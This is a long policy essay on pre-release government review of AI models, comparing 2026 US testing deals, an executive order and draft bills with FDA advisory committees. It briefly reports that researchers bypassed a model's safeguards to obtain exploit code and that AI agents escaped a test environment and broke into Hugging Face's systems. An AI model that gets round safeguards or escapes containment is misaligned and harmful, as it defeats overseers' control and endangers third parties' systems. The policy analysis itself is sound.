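# Mandatory consultation with an independent expert body before AI deployment

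## What consultation before deployment means, and what AI evaluators can do now

A mandatory consultation law forbids someone to act until a body of experts has reviewed the plan. American law has for decades applied such rules to nuclear reactors and to federal projects that might harm rare species. Since 2023, several governments have run institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one current proposal would require developers to consult such an institute before releasing a new model. Any such rule has to settle who prevails when the experts disagree with the party that wants to act.

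A few terms apply across fields. The acting party is whoever wants to take the action under review, such as a federal agency planning a dam or a company about to release an AI model. The expert reviewer is the body that someone must or may consult before the action goes ahead. Consultation is a compulsory or requested review after which someone other than the reviewer still makes the decision. Approval, or licensing, is stricter because the action is unlawful until a regulator approves it. An adverse finding is the reviewer's formal conclusion that the proposed action fails the legal standard. An override is a designated authority's decision to let the action proceed despite an adverse finding.

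### How much force a review can have

Two reviews can use the same kind of experts and the same kind of evidence and still leave the acting party in very different positions. From the weakest to the strongest:

- No review. The acting party decides alone, and any testing it does is its own affair.
- Advice on request. A decision-maker may ask experts for an opinion and may ignore the answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its advisory committees in this way when it decides on new medicines.
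- Compulsory published advice. The review has to happen and the public can read the result, but the decision-maker remains free to disagree. In nuclear licensing, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reports publicly on reactor applications and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then decides.
- A finding that binds unless someone overrides it. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency whose project draws an adverse finding from the government's wildlife agencies must in practice change the project or win an exemption from a special committee.
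- Approval. The regulator's consent is itself the condition for acting, so doubt or delay on its part keeps the action unlawful.

Even when a review remains legally voluntary, an authority that holds some other power over a company can make a request nearly as binding as an order. Much of what happened to American AI models in 2026 fits that description.

### The institutes and their agreements

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The British government founded the first in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Biden administration announced an American counterpart at almost the same time and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine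 (2026) describes the American testing programme as an attempt to mirror institutes abroad. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither government gave its institute the power to demand a model or stop a release, so both institutes have worked with what developers agree to hand over.

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, CAISI has since renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, promised "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research". A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities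 or behaviour before the developer releases or uses it. "Frontier AI" in the title refers to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The tests concentrate on three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply versions of their models with few or no guardrails, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted similar terms in 2024. Testers need these versions because a model that refuses a dangerous request shows little of what it could do for someone who got past the refusal. CAISI oversees the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) group, which runs the tests with staff from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. TRAINS has not disclosed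 its benchmarks. The nearest public example of CAISI's methods is a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals, which combined nine public benchmarks with an internal test of translating software tools between programming languages.

Testers also try to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours on this before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses.

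Outsiders learn little about what these tests find. The administration announced the May agreements without disclosing their terms or what it would expect a developer to change after a bad result. The following month, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, a newsletter from a San Francisco non-profit, relayed reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. On the scale above, the American arrangement therefore counts as a weak form of advice on request. At the FDA, the regulator asks for the advice, whereas at CAISI the company that wants to release the model volunteers for the test and decides what to do about the results.

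### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year removing requirements on AI developers. It seems to have changed course mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems on its own. By May, officials were considering an order that would require approval before deployment. An intermediate version of the order would have included a 90-day review before release, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a site that collects law firms' publications.

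The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Its full text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to build two things. One was a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework, worked out with developers, through which a company can do the following:

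- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- choose, together with the government, which trusted partners get early access.

Under the middle item, the government gets access to a model up to 30 days before other partners do, with no minimum review period. News accounts often shorten this inaccurately to "30 days before public release". The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was unremarkable at hacking would fall outside the order, even though CAISI's own agreements cover biology.

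CAISI does not appear in the text. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, while the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA do the designing. The Center for AI Safety newsletter, again relying on press reports, attributed this to officials who wanted national security questions about AI to stay with the traditional security agencies. CAISI, which has the most experience testing models under agreements with their developers, thus lost its central role just as the testing gained presidential backing.

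The order's omissions matter as much as its provisions in determining who prevails. It sets no standard that a model must meet, provides no form of adverse finding, and does not require a company to wait, reply or change anything if the testers are alarmed. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause means only that this order creates no licensing power. Agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

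### The August framework and the SI Force

On 3 August an official confirmed to reporters that the voluntary framework was ready but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to go through it. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) wrote that only the companies at the meeting would see the document. Some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

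One known addition to the June order is that the framework covers only closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and sells access to. It exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is an odd place to draw the line for review before release, because a company can withdraw a closed model after launch but cannot recall an open one that people have already copied.

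At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described it as a continuation of self-regulation. In early October, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

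The SI Force's main product so far is a set of deadlines for the September promises, which it agreed on 3 December with the six signatories (SpaceX now stands in for xAI, which it owns). The White House published the deadlines in a post on X, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

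The pledges remain voluntary, and none of them requires a company to delay a release. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could keep every pledge and still launch a new model before its auditor had looked at it. The company also picks the auditor. The SI Force has no stated role in examining models, and none of the five commitments involves giving a model to the government.

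### Whether release already needs approval

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a 4 December 2026 briefing from the AI policy publication Transformer, described a Senate bill that would require approval before an advanced model's release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this description is right, the United States already has an unwritten licensing system, even though the record above makes release look like the developer's decision alone.

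No federal statute sets up such a system. The June order disclaims one, the September accord is voluntary, and the bill Hashim and colleagues described was one of three then before Congress that would create a power to block dangerous models. Among state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has attracted the most attention. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing it to matter well beyond the state. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they do not need the state's consent to release a model.

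The case for "in effect" rests on the events of June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from accessing either version, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

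The directive came in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that much weaker models could do the same and that the technique exposed none of the capabilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. The Center for AI Safety newsletter was more critical. It argued that Anthropic had itself judged the version without strong safeguards too risky for public release, so an easy way around the safeguards would be a national security problem by the company's own reasoning.

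Anthropic then trained a new classifier for the product, a smaller automated system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless coding work more often. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic, which stood to gain from the review, says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards during this stage and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

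The government stopped a model in this episode, but it is a poor example of an evaluation stopping one. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the launch went ahead. The trouble came afterwards, from researchers at a third company, and the Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers, outside the testing arrangements. According to Anthropic, the letter it received gave no specific details of the national security concern. If CAISI or the NSA reached anything like an adverse finding, it played no visible part in the order.

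The legal basis was also new. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the department sends such letters fairly regularly about semiconductors bound for China, but that a ban on access by every foreign national had no precedent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two other new features. The department appeared to treat a model itself as a controlled item, where earlier rules had dealt with model weights or source code. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. By the end of June one of Anthropic's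 customers, with employees in Canada, had sued to have the directive set aside. Even on the department's reading, the licence requirement concerned foreigners' access, and Americans lost the model only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from anyone else.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which began the same month, comes closer to an example of a review changing a release. The company showed the models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners on 26 June. Mayer Brown reported that OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process for later models. According to 高, officials had to approve the early users one by one. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, another DeepLearning.AI article, recorded that the wider release followed in July. The government therefore saw the models before a delay of some days or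 weeks. But OpenAI gave only the government's request as its reason, which does not show what, if anything, the testers had found.

An earlier intervention had less effect. In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos Preview, citing security and a possible shortage of computing power for government users. By mid-June Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations.

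The phrase "in effect" describes the government's bargaining power fairly well for the companies with the strongest closed models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Anthropic's experience that June would have made this clear to OpenAI. But the evidence comes mostly from two companies in a single month, and the framework does not apply to developers of open-weight models. The phrase is also inaccurate as a description of the law, because a licensing system has a standard, an application, a decision and usually an appeal, and the White House arrangements have none of these in public view. Anthropic complained of this on the night of the directive, saying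 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

That absence also makes it hard to apply an older regime directly to AI. Under the Endangered Species Act, the acting party is a federal agency, which must follow the statute and defend its decisions in court. At the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a company applies for permission and cannot sell the drug or run the reactor without it. Even purely advisory experts have some influence at these two regulators, because they advise an official who can say no. An AI developer in December 2026 needs no general federal permit to release a model. If CAISI's testers find something worrying, the company that built the model decides whether to go ahead, and no public official has a legal duty to decide anything. A consultation law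 for AI would have to either require an official to make a decision that the experts could inform, or bind the company directly to their findings.

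## The case against making release wait for a government review

Either kind of consultation law would let officials delay an AI release. Several policy writers, most of them at free-market think tanks, argue that no government body should have that power. They made much of their case in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers might have to show their models were "proven safe" before release, as drug companies do at the FDA.

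Most of these writers accept testing but object to making it mandatory. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) opposed government approval but asked Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate models with developers. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, suggested that developers voluntarily let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute goes further. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe his position as "permissionless innovation", under which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry write voluntary standards.

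### What waiting costs

The argument from delay rests on three premises:

- Developers work in cycles of months, and timing matters in a competitive market.
- Federal safety reviews are much slower. Castro's example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.
- While a review runs, people who would benefit from the model go without it.

If all three hold, a compulsory review could easily do the public more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) compared such delays to the FDA holding back promising medicines. The Fable 5 shutdown was a small example of the harm, since users lost the model for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute expect a further loss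 that nobody will see. In remarks quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, they predicted that companies facing arbitrary intervention would "slow-walk new models".

Delay can also hurt security. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview. Dean Ball recounted in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Sacks praised OpenAI for releasing the model widely, because people defending computer systems could then use it.

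The aircraft comparison overstates the likely wait. Even the 90-day review dropped from the June order would have been far shorter, and a law can cap the time. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory but let the developer release on schedule if CAISI is late, a rule known as default clearance. CAISI could not block the release even if it finished on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that such a rule has force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. A developer can also give some defenders early access during the wait, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The wait would still burden ordinary users and other defenders, and the burden grows with the length of the review, but even Ball and Frazier think two or three weeks is justified.

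### Political leverage

The power to delay releases would also give officials something to bargain with. Castro argued that once a company needs permission, "technical decisions inevitably become political ones". He said Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial models. The James Madison Institute likewise feared that officials would block models to win political concessions, for example by asking a company why its model disagreed with federal policy. Castro added that an AI model resembles a publication more than a drug, and that the United States has long rejected government approval before publication.

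This objection is serious, but the events of June 2026 weaken it as an argument against a review law. Without such a law, officials still gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a statute the government can act only through strained uses of other laws, such as export controls.

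Some critics of licensing now say much the same. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, still considered an "FDA for AI" undesirable but judged the White House's informal system worse in some respects, because a licensing statute would at least require public reasons and allow an appeal. Londoño therefore asked Congress for a regime limited to significant risks, with firm checks on the regulator. Ball similarly noted that the real FDA must explain a refusal in writing and can refuse only on grounds that Congress has set. The fear of political abuse thus supports narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal at least as strongly as it supports having no review.

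### Small firms and foreign rivals

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argued that licensing protects the leading companies from competition. A developer has to pay for compliance before it can sell the model. OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb that expense, but a start-up may not be able to, so licensing leaves fewer competitors. It also pushes the remaining companies towards similar products, because all of them must meet the same requirements. Lyons was not surprised that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

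Legislators can answer much of this with a size threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies, regardless of the particular model or use. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, a new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model and still fall below that threshold.

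Foreign competition is harder to address through legislation. Castro argued that an American review would burden American companies without keeping the capability from determined criminals, because other countries will keep producing frontier models and anyone will be able to download the open-weight ones.

Holding back an American model delays criminals only until a foreign model catches up, so the value of a review depends on how far behind foreign models are. Suppose a foreign open-weight model will match a dangerous American one three months after the American model is ready. Holding the American model for one month delays criminals by a month. Holding it for six months delays them by only three, because they switch to the foreign model, while American users wait the full six. If the foreign model already matches the American one, the delay achieves nothing. This objection therefore limits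 how long a useful review can last, but it rules out review altogether only where there is no gap.

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." That is a reason to doubt a review that covers only some developers, but it also supports covering as many as the law can reach.

### Lawsuits and incident reports

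Lyons would rely on liability instead. He argues that developers know their own models best and have commercial and reputational reasons to be careful. Lawsuits give them another reason by making them pay for the harm they cause. Over time, the cases also show which capabilities and design choices injure people, and industry standards can develop from that experience. His main evidence is that Anthropic found the danger in Mythos Preview through its own tests and restricted access without a government order.

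Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion available for damages and a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so further testing that would remove the risk for $100 million is worth the cost to society. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million, and it is better off financially if it skips the tests. If the worst outcome were $10 billion, the developer would bear the whole loss and its incentives would match society's. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the insured amount.

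These figures are invented, but the problem can arise with losses well below a trillion dollars. The draft Great American AI Act counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. A developer just over the draft's $500 million revenue threshold would need all its revenue from about two years to pay for the smallest such loss.

Liability also works only if courts accept that the law covers AI. Just Security described an industry strategy in which companies tell legislators that general law already provides adequate safeguards, then argue in court that the same law does not cover AI's unique features. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are now testing whether the law applies. Liability is therefore a reasonable way to handle common, moderate harms that courts can trace to a product, but a poor way to handle rare disasters.

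Incident reporting is meant to catch problems before they grow. The draft would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such a duty needs a clear definition of an incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* noted that OpenAI did not report its May 2026 RubyGems incident, and that the company has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thought uncertainty about the scope of the EU duty might be partly to blame.

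### Resilience

Another argument is that the effort should go instead into repairing vulnerable systems, which is the lasting remedy. Castro pointed out that critical systems already run insecure code and outdated equipment, which attackers exploit without advanced AI. Better models make such attacks easier, and some developer will eventually release one, so on this view a review before release only postpones the problem.

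Ball and Frazier share the concern about weak defences but conclude that defenders need warning. They cite a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take people 20 hours. Developers learn of such abilities weeks or months before the small businesses and local governments that will have to cope with them.

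Under the Ball and Frazier plan, CAISI would test the model and pass any alarming result to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. If CISA's director judged a significant incident likely and imminent, the agency could use an existing emergency fund to find and fix weaknesses. These repairs take time, so a short wait before release can help build resilience. The plan's weakness is that it is voluntary. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* objected that developers can quit voluntary testing at any time, and argued that a model that fails a review should not reach the public.

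The argument for resilience is also more convincing for software than for biology, since nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen in a few weeks. But its advocates are right that a review at public release misses some dangers, such as an agent that causes harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI listed that breach among serious containment failures announced that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute.

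### Private auditors in place of a government reviewer

Some opponents of requiring government review before release want private bodies to provide outside scrutiny. Ball takes the idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that the public should decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. She would have competing private regulators, supervised by the government, handle the technical question of how to keep a model within that limit.

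The Great American AI Act draft contains the most detailed American version. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. It relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that hold a government licence. The sponsors' case for them, in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), is that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and analyses in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the system would work like this:

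1. CAISI licenses the IVOs. It can revoke a licence if an IVO loses its independence, uses obsolete methods or breaks the rules.
2. Each large developer publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.
3. Within a year of the law's enactment, and every six months after that, the developer hires an IVO and gives it unredacted records.
4. The IVO checks whether the developer obeys the law and whether its framework is good enough, and describes any failure or material weakness in a report to CAISI.
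5. CAISI can order an extra audit, for instance after a safety incident or a substantial change to a model.
6. The IVO may refer violations to the US attorney general or to participating state attorneys general, and must do so if a catastrophe is imminent. Developers face fines of up to $1 million a day.

None of these rules requires a developer to wait for a review before releasing a model. The developer must publish a risk assessment of a new model by the day of deployment, but audits happen on a fixed schedule, so a model could be on sale for months before an IVO examines it. Stopping a developer would take a court injunction, which attorneys general could seek if the developer violated the transparency rules.

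Illinois has a simpler version in SB 315, which the state legislature passed shortly before the draft appeared. It requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits but does not set up a licensing system for the auditors. DLA Piper noted that the comparable California and New York laws do not require audits. The federal draft would displace all three state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance for that reason. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, keeps the licensed verifiers.

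The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) departs from Hadfield's division of labour in one important way. Under the draft, mitigation is "acceptable" when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Deciding what chance of mass death is worth what benefit is the kind of choice Hadfield assigns to the public, but the draft leaves it, case by case, to an auditor that the developer hires.

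Auditors also have weak incentives to be thorough. The draft shields IVOs from claims over losses caused by models they have audited, so an IVO that misses a danger mainly risks its licence. Under an earlier plan of Ball's, quoted in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, companies that submitted to a private regulator would be protected from lawsuits, but they would all lose that protection if the government revoked the regulator's licence. That plan put more pressure on companies by giving them good reason to avoid a lax regulator.

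Private audits still require a capable government body that can recognise a bad auditor. Third Way put CAISI's budget at $15 million, while the draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Two of Lyons' objections to government vetting also apply to private audits. Large companies can afford them more easily, and a clean report can give false comfort about a system whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

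### What would change the holders' minds

Ball has been the most open about this. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80,000 Hours, 2025), he said government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He also told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a bad arrangement. On that view, a demonstrated problem might justify government action, but a forecast of danger would not. By June 2026, after Mythos and the Fable 5 shutdown, he was calling for Congress to pass a law with real limits on both industry and government. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, so his later views come with a commercial interest. Bullock saw a similar shift among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed the national security risks for months before Mythos appeared.

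Castro, Lyons and Londoño named no result that would make them accept a compulsory wait, but readers can infer some from their premises. Castro's case would weaken if reviews reliably ended within weeks and foreign models stayed well behind. Lyons would have to reconsider if a disaster left a developer unable to pay its victims, or if government tests proved good at predicting real harm. The most persuasive evidence would be a case, unlike the Fable 5 episode, in which government testers found, in time to prevent harm, a serious danger that the developer and its private auditor had both missed.

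## The case for advice on request: FDA advisory committees

The FDA picks the experts who serve on its advisory committees, whereas a developer that hires its own auditor picks its own reviewer. The agency usually consults a committee only when a decision is hard. The committee debates the evidence in public and generally votes before a government official decides.

Defenders of this arrangement see approving a drug as partly a value judgement. Trials can estimate how many patients a drug will help or harm, but someone must still decide how much risk a dying patient may take, and defenders think this should be someone the public can hold responsible. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, telling an industry meeting in 2023 that committees did not exist "to produce gladiator votes". He said approval decisions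 "should be made by full-time civil servants".

Public meetings also leave a record. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, noted that people who think the FDA got an approval wrong can often consult the committee's transcript. The FDA consults committees only about difficult cases, so easy ones do not have to wait. An AI regulator could consult a panel about the few models that worried it and let the rest go ahead.

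### When the FDA has to ask

The FDA commissioner may send any matter to an advisory committee when that seems to be in the public interest, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. McGuireWoods' *New FDA Advisory Committee Guidelines* (2008) describes guidance the FDA issued that August on when to consult a committee and how committees should vote. The guidance favours consulting one when a matter attracts great public interest, is highly controversial or needs special expertise. The manufacturer of a high-risk medical device can generally insist on a panel.

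In 2007, Congress added a requirement for drugs whose active ingredient is new to the market. Before approving one, the FDA must either refer it to an advisory committee or summarise in its decision letter why it did not. The same rule covers biological products such as vaccines.

The FDA's duty to refer new drugs to an advisory committee or explain why it did not has not stopped referrals from falling, probably because a short explanation satisfies it. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports a study of 482 new drugs and biological products from 2010 to 2021. Only 114 went to a committee before approval, and the yearly share fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. The researchers found the FDA's reasons for not referring drugs broad, and asked it to publish criteria that outsiders could check.

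### The meeting and the vote

Committees include physicians, researchers, biostatisticians, patient advocates and consumer representatives, according to an FDA recruitment notice (2026). The agency also adds temporary voting members who know the disease in question, and they can easily outnumber the standing members. In late July 2026 the committee on cell and gene therapies had only four standing members, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*, yet 13 people voted at its meeting that week on a melanoma drug.

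At a typical meeting, the company and the FDA's own scientists present their analyses, which may conflict. Members of the public then speak, and the committee discusses the FDA's questions and votes. Each member then explains their vote. Members used to vote one after another, but the agency switched to simultaneous voting because early votes might sway later ones, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*.

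The FDA writes the questions its advisory committees vote on, which gives it considerable control over what a vote can mean. In 2019 it asked an advisory committee whether approval of selinexor, a blood cancer drug, should wait for the results of another trial. The committee voted yes, 8–5, but the FDA approved the drug before the results arrived. When a committee gave similar advice about a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, the FDA waited. Statistics record both votes as a "no", although the advisers had recommended delay rather than rejection.

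Advisory committee votes do not bind the FDA. *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, a regulation reproduced on FindLaw, gives the commissioner "sole discretion" over the action that follows.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied all types of FDA advisory committees, including those for devices, from 2008 to 2015. They took one yes-or-no vote from each of 376 meetings and compared it with what the FDA did over the following year. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time. In 75% of those cases it was stricter than its advisers, most often because it did not approve a new product the committee had supported.

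*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 (88%) of the 298 meetings where the two could be compared. But when the FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it usually ended up more lenient.

The two studies seem to contradict each other about the usual direction of disagreement. Their samples differ, but the main reason is how long the researchers waited before checking what the FDA had done. Zhang and colleagues stopped at one year, while Daval and colleagues also followed each drug to November 2022, which for the oldest votes was more than twelve years. Their figures for new drugs at both points show how much this matters:

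| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

The later column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, the FDA was the stricter party in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found. That balance later reversed as companies returned with more data. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, noted that 29 of the 48 new products the FDA had held back in the earlier study eventually won approval. Among approved drugs in the later study, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote but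 700 days after a negative one. Many of the 20 "lenient" approvals therefore probably rested on evidence that the committee never saw.

The FDA also looks slow when its advisers want it to restrict a drug. In the Zhang sample, it went against the committee in 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures such as new warnings or withdrawals, and in 12 of those 13 cases it had not taken the recommended step within a year. With longer follow-up, Daval and colleagues found that the FDA agreed with the committee in 23 of 26 safety votes. So delay accounts for at least some of the apparent strictness or leniency in these studies.

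*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) summarises a commentary by Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, who drew a stronger conclusion from the long-run figures. She wrote that the agency "appears to have been looking for reasons to approve drugs". The one-year figures give this little support, since the FDA followed positive and negative votes about equally often. The approvals within a year of a negative vote fit her reading better, but there were only eight in twelve years.

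### Eteplirsen, 2016

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departs from its advisers more often when the advisers are divided. The committee on eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, split almost evenly. Duchenne is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Patients lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and the drug helps about 13% of them make a shortened version. Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied mainly on a study of 12 boys.

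Sarepta could seek accelerated approval, which requires a drug to affect a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients and lets the company prove the benefit later. The marker here was dystrophin. In April 2016, after hours of testimony from patients and parents, the committee voted 7–6 that the dystrophin evidence did not meet even that standard. It also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the study had not shown the drug to be effective.

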